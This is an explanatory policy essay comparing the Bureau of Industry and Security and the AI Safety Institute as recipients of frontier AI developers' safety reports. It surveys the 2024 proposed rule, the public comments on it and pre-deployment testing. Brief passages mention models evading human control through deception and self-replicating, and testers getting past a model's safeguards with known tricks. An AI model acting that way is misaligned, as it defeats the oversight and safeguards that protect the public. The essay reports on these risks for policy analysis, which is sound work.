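# Should frontier AI developers have reported to the AI Safety Institute instead of the Bureau of Industry and Security?

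## What were developers asked to report, and to whom?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). In section 4.2(a), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building the most powerful AI models to tell the federal government how they train the models, how they guard them against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The Department of Commerce assigned the collection of those reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency best known for export controls, which limit the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly. By then Commerce also had an AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose staff tested advanced models and wrote guidance on them. This raised the question of whether companies should have reported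 their safety findings to BIS or to AISI.

### Three agencies in one department

AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is an agency of the Commerce Department. Sending the reports to AISI would have kept them under the same cabinet secretary, so the dispute is smaller than it may sound, though the two offices do very different work.

BIS writes and enforces binding rules. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, BIS is one of three primary operating units, out of 12, that issue the vast majority of the department's regulations. Besides administering export controls, BIS surveys the defense industrial base, the companies whose products the military depends on. It does so under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct and question industry for national defense.

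NIST does measurement science and writes standards, most of them voluntary. AISI was its newest part. Khan (2023), in *Statement of Saif Khan*, introduced all three bodies to a House committee that December on behalf of Commerce. The department intended AISI to remain "the hub" of the government's research, guidance and testing on AI safety, Khan told the committee, while BIS would send developers "ongoing surveys" about how they build advanced models and keep them safe. (AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.)

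Commerce had settled on this split before AISI existed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, a press release from the day Biden signed the order, assigned the technical work on AI safety to NIST and the task of invoking the DPA and requiring reports to BIS. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo did not announce AISI until November, so nobody weighed it against BIS as a recipient in October 2023. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies to give their information to "the Federal Government", without naming a bureau in that passage.

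### The contents of the reports

Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and suits a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards.

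The order called for three kinds of information from these developers: training activities and their protection, the ownership and protection of model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous capabilities. BIS's proposal, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), added a catch-all for other information on safety, reliability or national security risks, and attributed all four kinds to the order. A few lines later, however, the same notice refers to "obligations 1–3", which fits what Biden signed.

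Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they built models, also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

| Information | Source of the duty | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training, with the physical and cyber protections around it | Order and proposed rule | Industrial and security |
| Ownership and possession of model weights, and their protection | Order and proposed rule | Industrial and security |
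| Red-team results, and the company's measures in response | Order and proposed rule | Technical safety |
| Other information on safety, reliability or national security risks | Proposed rule only | Mostly technical safety |
| Existence, location and power of large computing clusters | Order and proposed rule | Industrial |

The right-hand column is a judgment, and its categories overlap somewhat. How well a company protects its weights also affects public safety, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards. But the division matters for choosing a recipient. An official with no background in AI can record a cluster's location and size, but a red-team result is harder to interpret. If testers report that a model gave no useful help with a biological weapon, the finding means little unless the reader knows how hard they tried, what expertise they had, and what they counted as help.

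The order required companies to report results from red-team testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", a part of Commerce, which had 270 days to produce that guidance. The reporting duty had to start within 90 days, so until the guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on certain dangers. These were lowering the barrier to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. BIS dropped the link to NIST's guidance in its proposal. The operative text covers results of "relevant AI red-team testing" and mentions neither NIST nor AISI.

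### The survey of January 2024

BIS began collecting information before it had a rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, it issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Raimondo had just described the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), companies would have to tell the government about models they trained with a significant amount of computing power, and share information on their safety testing.

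In public, officials emphasized the survey's safety results. Three days after it went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) presented it as a way to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results". By October, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. Commerce did not say in that document how many companies had answered or what the tests had shown. Still, the arrangement had been tried, because companies had already sent technical safety results to Commerce through a BIS survey.

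### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024. It had two triggers, and either was enough.

One was a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold would need at least a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run at the threshold for models, and longer in practice because real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum. Biden's order had used the same operation counts as interim limits, but it covered only clusters housed in one datacenter, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the networking speed and dropped the single-datacenter condition.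 It left models trained mainly on biological sequence data to a separate survey. The order had set a much lower limit for those models, 10^23 operations.

Both triggers were based on hardware and computation, so a company did not first have to decide whether its model was dangerous. This was useful because the company might not know until it had trained and tested the model.

The procedure then ran as follows.

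1. Each quarter, by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January, a company above either threshold emails BIS to identify what it plans to do in the next six months. An email in April covers plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends the company questions. The company has 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
3. If BIS finds a notification or an answer incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit, and BIS can repeat the demand until it is satisfied.
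4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for more time.

A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter and could stop after seven confirmations in a row. Companies that had completed the January survey would report only additions and changes.

In the initial email, developers would tell BIS little more than that they planned a large training run or cluster. They would provide the technical details later, in answers to questions written by BIS. Those questions had to address the four kinds of information but "may not be limited to" them. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, said this phrase gave BIS "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". Bullock also expected the bureau to build institutional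 knowledge by doing the work.

Both points make the choice of recipient matter more. Under this design, the recipient's staff decide what to ask about a red-team test, whether the answer is complete and what to follow up, with a one-week deadline for each clarification. Forwarding the answers to AISI afterwards would not have let AISI make those decisions.

The reporting burden was modest. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that its survey would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person. Because few companies would report but their answers would be complicated, the hard part for the government would have been understanding the reports.

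### Why BIS wanted the information

BIS justified the rule as a study of the defense industrial base. It reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, that dual-use foundation models could improve those products, and that American defense suppliers would need such models to stay competitive. BIS concluded that the government had to know how many companies were developing these models, and what characteristics the models had, to judge whether it should stimulate more development.

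BIS wanted to know how developers trained and tested their models because a defense supplier cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably where an accident could kill someone. It wanted to know about cybersecurity because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model. Adversaries and non-state actors might also use models to develop weapons, so BIS wanted the red-team results both to decide whether the defense industrial base needed investment in response and to see whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

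This reasoning works well for counting companies and clusters, which is the kind of information industrial surveys collect, but less well for testing whether a model can replicate itself. A military buyer would want to know the result of that test, but so would everyone else, for reasons that have little to do with procurement. BIS still planned to run the whole scheme under its existing paperwork clearance for industrial surveys. According to BIS, most of those surveys ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, financial performance and production, and some add "a few non-standard questions".

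In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the rule as building on a "long history" of defense industrial base surveys. The comparison has some merit, and BIS had even assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. But as Bullock points out, the earlier surveys were mostly one-off efforts, each ending in a long report on the state of an industry. The new reports would have continued indefinitely, and their uses could have shifted as the models changed. That is closer to standing oversight of a technology than to a survey, regardless of where the rule sat in the regulations.

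### What became of the rule

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. It welcomed views on every aspect of the proposal and asked specifically about the quarterly schedule, how the data would be collected and stored, and the thresholds, but not about who should receive the reports.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Biden administration's last regulatory agenda, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reproduced in December 2024, had listed the proposed rule at the "final rule stage". The rule was still listed at that stage in September 2025, under Trump, in the agenda that appears in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New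 Tech Controls* (2025).

BIS had not finalized its proposed rule by July 2026. A final rule would have added a section 702.7 to the federal regulations on industrial surveys, but that part still ends at 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online copy, current to 20 July 2026. The proposal most likely lapsed without being formally withdrawn, though this is less certain. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda, does not list it among the withdrawn rules, but the summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so this is weak evidence.

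## Whom did commenters want to receive the reports?

Almost no commenters argued about who should receive the reports. Of fifteen organizations that commented on the proposed rule, none appears to have asked for AISI or NIST to receive the reports instead of BIS. The fifteen include OpenAI, Anthropic, three business associations and several AI safety nonprofits. The docket holds other comments, so someone else may have made the request.

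Three of the 15 commenters wanted AISI to see some of the results or wanted BIS to follow AISI's guidance, and a fourth wanted BIS to pass safety information to other bodies. Ten accepted BIS as the recipient. Five of them praised BIS's plan or experience, or proposed giving it more to do, and the other five did not discuss who should receive the reports. The remaining commenter, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, is a libertarian advocacy group that, according to Bullock, objected to using the DPA for this purpose at all.

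### Comments that gave AISI a part

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, came closest of any commenter to asking for the reports to go to AISI. MIRI (2024) advised BIS to sort the information it collected into three tiers of secrecy. The top tier would hold algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and the details of companies' cybersecurity. The middle tier would hold information that BIS could share with particular agencies or trusted partners but need not publish, and the bottom tier would hold general information that could do little harm if it leaked. MIRI's example for the middle tier was the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, which "should likely be shared with NIST US AISI".

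This would nearly divide the reports by subject, with AISI seeing the safety results and BIS guarding most closely the material that would help a thief. But MIRI still wanted BIS to request the information. It gave the bureau a list of seven kinds of dangerous-capability test to ask about, from biological weapons to AI systems that speed up AI research, and suggested that BIS also request companies' internal forecasts and their plans for shutting down dangerous development. It did not propose that AISI help write those questions or follow up on the answers. MIRI also told BIS to make sure it had access to the right expertise to assess the information it received about the security of computing clusters, but did not say where that expertise would come from.

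METR, another Berkeley nonprofit, wanted AISI's work to influence the results before they reached BIS. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) rewrote the clause on red-team testing. METR tests AI systems for capabilities that could threaten public safety on a large scale. It had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, and it belonged to a consortium that NIST had set up for AISI.

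METR's main change was to restore the link to NIST that BIS had dropped. Developers would report results "based on relevant guidance from NIST AI 800-1", AISI's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. METR also put back the dangers listed in Biden's order, such as self-replication and help with biological weapons.

METR's third change replaced "performance" with "safety" in a phrase BIS had copied from the White House's order, "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous. METR fairly called the change a technicality. Still, anyone who runs such tests would probably notice the mistake, and the proposed rule would have had BIS staff writing detailed questions on the same subject every quarter.

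METR also suggested that BIS ask for scores on tests including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous biological knowledge, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Some developers run studies that compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. METR wanted them to report the types of questions, the participants' experience, how much time participants had, the software built around the model, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. It expected newer tests to supplement or replace the ones it listed, so somebody would have had to keep the list up to date.

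METR's arrangement has the practical advantage that AISI would not have needed the power to compel anyone, because writing guidance was already its job and BIS would have compelled developers to answer. But the arrangement would not have given AISI access to the answers. About access, METR asked only that BIS publish guidelines on how it might share the information inside and outside the bureau.

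The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, wanted BIS to adopt AISI's approach when deciding who had to report. The center, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with a lot of it may be harmless and one trained with less may be dangerous. It recommended thresholds based on performance, in line with AISI's draft guidance that developers assess a model's risks by its capabilities.

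This would have made BIS much more dependent on AISI, although the center did not draw that conclusion. An official can compare a reported number of operations with a threshold without knowing much about AI, but deciding whether a model performs well enough to count requires choosing tests and judging the scores. BIS would have needed that expertise just to work out which companies had to report. It would probably also have lost its advance warning, since companies were to report plans up to six months ahead and nobody can test a model before it exists. MIRI preferred to keep computing power as the trigger, considering it an imperfect measure but the best available.

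The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had the most developed plan for moving information out of BIS. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended clear criteria for when BIS should share safety-critical information and with whom. BIS could then tag groups of reports on a given issue and send them to particular bodies for a set period. More ambitiously, BIS could become a clearing house that processes and triages reports before passing them on. These recommendations referred to "other entities" and did not single out AISI, though AISI would have been an obvious destination.

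As a clearing house, BIS would have had to recognize which results were alarming, and if its staff misjudged a red-team result, the people able to correct them might never have seen it. With tagging, BIS could have sent every report on biological risk to the same specialists without first deciding how serious each one was. Tagging is the better idea for anyone worried about BIS's expertise, and BIS would still have received the reports.

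### Comments that backed BIS

One commenter, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, pointed to BIS's expertise in protecting national security through export controls. SIIA (2024) recognized that expertise as "an important factor" in the decision to give the bureau this work, but it was acknowledging the government's choice more than arguing for it. Experience with export controls should help an agency handle sensitive technology and deal with the companies that make it, but it has little to do with interpreting a safety test.

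The rest of SIIA's comment gives some reason to doubt that BIS had the relevant knowledge. Referring to BIS's January survey, SIIA asked for room to give longer explanations, because developers apply many safeguards partly in the product built on a model, not only in the model itself. It thought asking whether the right safeguards were in place would often make more sense than focusing on a "pause" in development. It wanted BIS's questions to reflect what outside evaluators do, since evaluators usually aren't in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. It also warned that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was young, so BIS would have to keep refining its questions.

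These sound like objections from companies that had already tried to answer the survey. They are specific and concern the kind of testing that AISI did, though some may be self-serving. A developer might well dislike a question about pausing, for example, even if the question were a good one. SIIA's remedy was for BIS to consult industry, and it mentioned AI safety institutes only when asking BIS to keep its requirements compatible with those of other countries. Consulting industry was a weaker safeguard than advice from AISI would have been, because companies have an interest in shaping the questions they will have to answer.

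Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI, had a more direct reason for wanting a security agency to receive the reports. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the group strongly supported the proposed rule and considered it critical that "our security apparatus" have a clear view of what developers were doing. It also liked that BIS could change its questions as the technology changed.

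Encode Justice wanted BIS to also request information outside the quarterly schedule, both around the start or end of a large training run and in the two weeks before a public release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model. It calculated that, under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. With pre-release requests, BIS would have been examining a developer's safety testing while the developer was deciding whether to release the model.

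The Center for AI Policy, in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), praised BIS for "a well-designed process" and urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. It added that the scheme would depend on adequate resources and on communication between departments, such as regular meetings between BIS and the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to learn which advances mattered to the military. This example follows from BIS's account of the rule as a study of the defense industrial base. The center also hoped the reports would show whether companies were testing their models before releasing them, but such meetings would have helped less with that.

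The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wanted companies to send BIS far more than the bureau had asked for. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) recommends that companies give the bureau the raw data from red-team tests, including results that testers had set aside as anomalies. Companies would also provide an anonymous profile of each tester, covering their field, years of experience, previous red-team work and any financial tie to the developer.

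It had a good argument for this. Suppose that 100 biologists probe a model and find that, on average, it makes them 10% better at obtaining a biological weapon. Ten might have found a 20% improvement and another ten no improvement at all. A company that reports only the average hides the ten worst cases, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic. The Future of Life Institute also warned that tests by people without the right expertise could create a false sense of security. This also applies to the people who read the results, and the Future of Life Institute did not discuss whether BIS employed anyone who could interpret raw transcripts and outliers.

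The Future of Life Institute also called for a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, with sellers reporting major purchases and tracking where the chips went. This proposal suits BIS better, because BIS already controlled exports of advanced chips, and NIST, a measurement laboratory, would have been an odd choice to police their sale.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, addressed the problem of non-specialist readers more directly. It proposed that each company submit, alongside its test results, a short summary form written for a non-technical audience and highlighting whatever mattered most for defense. This would help an official with no background in AI, but it would let the company choose what to highlight.

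To partly address that difficulty, Palisade Research also proposed that BIS interview employees from several teams at each developer every quarter, and that any employee be able to write to the bureau to point out where the company's reports were inaccurate or misleading. IAPS and the Future of Life Institute also proposed letting developers' staff report directly to the government. All three wanted those reports to go to BIS, even though the staff's concerns would often have been about technical safety.

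### Comments that left the recipient alone

Two of the business associations did not discuss whether the reports should go to BIS or the AI Safety Institute. CCIA, in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, told BIS that it "understands and appreciates" the bureau's efforts, then asked for fewer reports and stronger protection of the data. It argued that quarterly reporting would strain BIS as well as the companies, because staff would have to review large amounts of broad information quickly. SIIA similarly argued that too much data could make the reports less useful. Both associations concluded that BIS should ask for less information, though involving an agency with more technical staff would have been another way to handle the volume.

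The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its letter to Secretary Raimondo, who oversaw both BIS and NIST and was well placed to reassign the work. The Chamber (2024) asked her for annual reports, clearer instructions and confidentiality. It said a single report would need input from people who run computing infrastructure, test models, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. Any single recipient, including AISI, would have found that range of subjects challenging.

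Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also accepted BIS as the recipient but was uneasy about the bureau's role in export controls. Mozilla (2024) acknowledged that the proposed rule did not directly discuss export controls, then repeated an earlier warning against applying these controls, which it called "a blunt instrument", to open-source AI. This is the only one of the comments to express a concern tied to the bureau's main work. A developer who publishes model weights for anyone to download might reasonably worry about sending details of its models to the agency that could restrict their release, though Mozilla did not go that far. It asked BIS to collect red-team results on bias and security flaws, and to share what it learned about cyber threats with AI companies and open-source projects.

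The developers mainly wanted limits on the reporting. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked only for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its answers. OpenAI asked BIS to request only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Bullock says that OpenAI made other requests but doesn't list them, so it is less certain than in Anthropic's case that the company said nothing about who should receive the reports. Neither company objected in principle to mandatory reports.

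### Why so few raised the question

This is partly because BIS did not ask who should receive the reports. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements* (2024) pointed companies to the three topics BIS particularly wanted views on. MIRI, SIIA, CCIA and the Center for AI Policy all organized their comments around those topics.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because commenters went well beyond the questions. Some proposed a national chip registry and quarterly interviews with developers' staff, and they could have proposed a different recipient too. Commenters also knew about AISI. METR worked with it, and Mozilla and the Center for Data Innovation had recently sent it comments on its draft guidance.

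More likely, they regarded the matter as settled. Commerce had given the job to BIS a year earlier, and BIS had already carried out one survey. The comments were on BIS's own regulations, so anyone who wanted AISI to take over would have had to ask BIS to give up the program. It was easier to ask for better questions or wider sharing. This is a guess, since none of the commenters explained their silence, but it is consistent with the comments that did mention AISI, which wanted to add it to BIS's scheme.

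The comments are therefore weak evidence that BIS was the better choice. Few of the organizations that accepted BIS as the recipient compared it with an alternative, and most of their requests, such as encrypted submission or fewer reports, would have applied equally to AISI. The comments are stronger evidence that informed people saw gaps in BIS's technical knowledge. METR suggested tests for BIS to ask about, SIIA tried to correct BIS's questions, and MIRI wanted AISI to see the answers.

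## Which agency was better able to understand the reports?

The commenters did not ask why BIS should receive the reports, but Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, had already asked AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, in an interview at CSIS on 31 July 2024. According to the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), Allen said that when asking who should be in charge of this reporting, "I sort of naturally think of you." Kelly replied that BIS held the regulatory role under the DPA, which explains who had the power to demand reports but not which agency would have understood them better.

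Nobody seems to have written out the argument behind Allen's instinct in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Red-team results mean little to a reader who is not a specialist.
2. AISI had specialists, who wrote the government's guidance on testing and tested new models themselves.
3. So developers should have sent their red-team results to AISI.

The claims about red-team results and AISI's specialists are largely true, although AISI had very few people. They don't quite show that developers should have reported to AISI, because its specialists can read a report that a company sends to another agency.

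### Why test results need specialist readers

AISI's own testing shows how easily a reader could misunderstand the reports. AISI and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards.

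On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model did about as well as similar models and, in most instances, significantly worse than human experts. When AISI then gave it bioinformatics tools, it sometimes beat the experts. If a company had truthfully reported only the score without tools, a specialist would have known to ask how the model did with them, but an official with no background in the subject might well have found the result reassuring.

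The hacking results are also easy to misread. The model solved 13 of AISI's 40 public challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British institute used a different set and found the new model ahead on apprentice-level tasks, by 36% to 29%. Someone reading only one institute's percentages could conclude that the model was slightly worse at hacking than other models, or clearly better, depending on the institute. NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

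Both institutes also found that they could usually get past the model's safeguards, AISI by using publicly known tricks. These results matched earlier research on other AI systems, so they were little help in judging whether Anthropic's model was unusually unsafe.

### How much expertise AISI had

AISI had some very good people. Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Kelly described him as one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. AISI's draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, set out seven objectives and 21 practices for developers.

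AISI also had access to the models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements from August 2024 under which Anthropic and OpenAI would let AISI examine their major new models before and after release. After the Claude test, the two institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model, and NIST (2024) published the technical report that December.

President Biden expanded this role on 24 October 2024 in a National Security Memorandum on AI. He made AISI the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing, and told it to try to test at least two of the most advanced models before their release. The memorandum left mandatory reporting with BIS, so separate offices in the Commerce Department handled testing and reporting.

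But AISI was tiny. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) put its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen, while the British government had given its institute around £100 million and dozens of researchers. AISI's parent agency, NIST, was short of money too. Its overall budget fell by more than 10% in the year that it received the $10 million, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. Reading reports every quarter would have taken some of AISI's few staff away from testing models.

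AISI also lacked some of the relevant knowledge. Kelly told Allen that the institute drew on defense and intelligence agencies for expertise on cyberattacks, and on the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, and Health and Human Services for biological risks. If AISI had received a worrying result about a pathogen, it would probably have had to consult one of those departments. AISI would have been better than BIS at reading the reports first, but other agencies would often have had to read them too.

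### What BIS brought, and what it could have borrowed

No comparable figure for BIS's technical staff seems to be public, so the two agencies can't be compared directly. The bureau had experts on advanced chips, because it controlled their export, and it understood how foreign governments try to obtain American technology. This would have helped with the reports on computing clusters and on protecting model weights from theft, where AISI had no obvious advantage. But the contact listed in the Federal Register for the proposed rule was in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, which runs the industrial surveys, so the bureau's chip experts may not have been the people reading the reports.

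Bullock argued that BIS would have gained expertise by collecting the reports. That is plausible, but AISI would have learned from them too, and it started with more expertise. Learning from reports is also slower than learning from tests, particularly when at most 15 companies are reporting. Bullock's argument shows that BIS could have overcome its lack of expertise, but not that BIS was the right choice.

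Kelly gave a better reply in the CSIS interview, where she said that AISI's work on testing would help inform the questions BIS asked, since both were part of "one Department of Commerce". If AISI had drafted the questions on red-team tests and read the answers, BIS could have remained the recipient, and this would have answered most of the expertise argument for reporting to AISI. But the proposed rule did not require BIS to consult AISI, so the arrangement depended on the two offices continuing to cooperate.

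AISI could also learn about models without seeing any reports. BIS acknowledged in the proposed rule that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore probably would not have triggered a report by itself, but AISI tested it. Kelly said AISI looked for substantial increases in capability, including in smaller models.

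However, voluntary access only works with willing companies. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help AISI with its guidelines, but Elon Musk's xAI had not. If a developer did not cooperate, a compulsory report might have been AISI's only way to see the developer's test results.

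### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

Three months before BIS proposed its rule, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* which officials would have to act on a dangerous capability and how those officials would learn of it.

The proposal was based on the way security researchers privately report software flaws so that they can be fixed before attackers find them. A developer, outside tester or whistleblower who found a dangerous capability would tell a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to working groups of "defenders", each led by an agency familiar with the risk. In one scenario, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which checks the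 result and warns the National Security Council. Other agencies then use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

O'Brien and colleagues saw a "coordination gap" in the reporting system under Biden's order. BIS took in reports, but no agency had both the job and the resources to pass them on to everyone who needed them. They doubted that BIS could share information collected under the DPA with other agencies on the scale required. They also worried that the DPA was a weak legal basis for permanent reporting, and wanted Congress to create a stronger system.

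They wanted the coordinator to have technical expertise, good relations with companies and other agencies, independence from any one party, and very strong security. They considered four homes for it:

- **BIS** already received reports, understood AI hardware from its export-control work, and had AISI nearby in the same department.
- **AISI** would have significant expertise in AI safety, and companies might be less wary of reporting to a body that was not a regulator.
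- **CISA** had experience in sharing information on cyber threats with most of the relevant agencies.
- **The Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies** had links to the national laboratories and to the officials responsible for nuclear weapons.

They concluded that no agency was an obvious choice to receive the reports. Part of their case for BIS was that AISI was in the same department, which implies that BIS would need help. Some dangers, such as a model copying itself to other computers, did not belong to any existing agency. The coordinator might have to track those itself, which would take strong expertise, and AISI looks like the best of the four in that respect.

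But AISI would have had to grow. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinator handling between 100 and 1,000 reports a year would initially need 15 staff and $8 million annually, including $6 million for staff. AISI had fewer than 15 employees in 2024, and $8 million was four-fifths of its budget. BIS's scheme would have been smaller, with fifteen companies reporting quarterly and producing 60 sets of answers a year, though each set might cover several dangerous capabilities. Even so, AISI could hardly have handled the work without more money.

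### A finding just after the deadline

To see how much the choice of agency would have mattered in practice, suppose that the proposed rule had been in force on 20 January 2025 (the day Trump in fact revoked the order), and that a developer discovered that day that one of its models could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The quarterly reporting deadline would have passed five days earlier.

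The company would not have had to report the discovery, because only large training runs and large clusters triggered reporting. If it had notified BIS of plans for either on 15 January, it might still have been answering the bureau's questions when it made the discovery, and its answers could have revealed it. But BIS set itself no deadline for sending questions. Otherwise, the next notification was due on 15 April, 85 days after the discovery, and even then the company only had to say what it was planning.

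The table assumes that the company reports the finding in its April notification, that the recipient sends its questions the same day, and that the company takes the full 30 days to answer and the full seven to clarify. It also assumes that BIS would take two weeks to forward the answers to AISI, which is a guess.

| Step | BIS alone | BIS forwards to AISI | Direct to AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sends its notification | 15 April (day 85) | 15 April (day 85) | 15 April (day 85) |
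| Company answers questions | 15 May (day 115) | 15 May (day 115) | 15 May (day 115) |
| AISI reads the answers | Never | 29 May (day 129) | 15 May (day 115) |
| Company clarifies its answers | 22 May (day 122), if BIS knows what to ask | 5 June (day 136) | 22 May (day 122) |

Sending the answers directly to AISI saves only the two weeks of forwarding. The other 115 days before AISI sees anything come from the timetable, which would have applied to AISI just as it did to BIS.

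Requiring companies to report important developments as they happened would have saved far more time. IAPS asked for such reports because rapid breakthroughs might fall between the quarterly deadlines. MIRI suggested giving companies about one business week to tell BIS of an unplanned training run above the threshold. If the same limit had applied to dangerous findings, BIS would have heard by 27 January. Even if BIS had then taken two weeks to forward the report, AISI would have known by 10 February, 94 days earlier than if it had received the quarterly answers directly. A one-week limit is not especially demanding. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

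With BIS as the only reader, the greater danger was that nobody would understand the findings. A company might have reported that its model scored below human experts on biology questions, without mentioning that it had never tested the model with tools. BIS might have accepted that answer as complete. Letting AISI read the answers might have prevented this, but faster reporting would not have.

### AISI's capacity after 2024

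The case for having specialists read the results is as strong as it was in 2024, but the case for relying on AISI to supply them is weaker. When Kelly left in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the government could match AISI's technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but she may well have been right. Two weeks later, Meyer relayed reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, starting with those still on probation, a group that included virtually all of AISI's staff, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. AISI's staff were not dismissed, but a single personnel decision could have left nobody to read the reports.

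The institute survived as CAISI and continued to test models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and concluded that they were less capable than leading American models and much easier to manipulate. It could test these models without compulsory reports because DeepSeek publishes its model weights.

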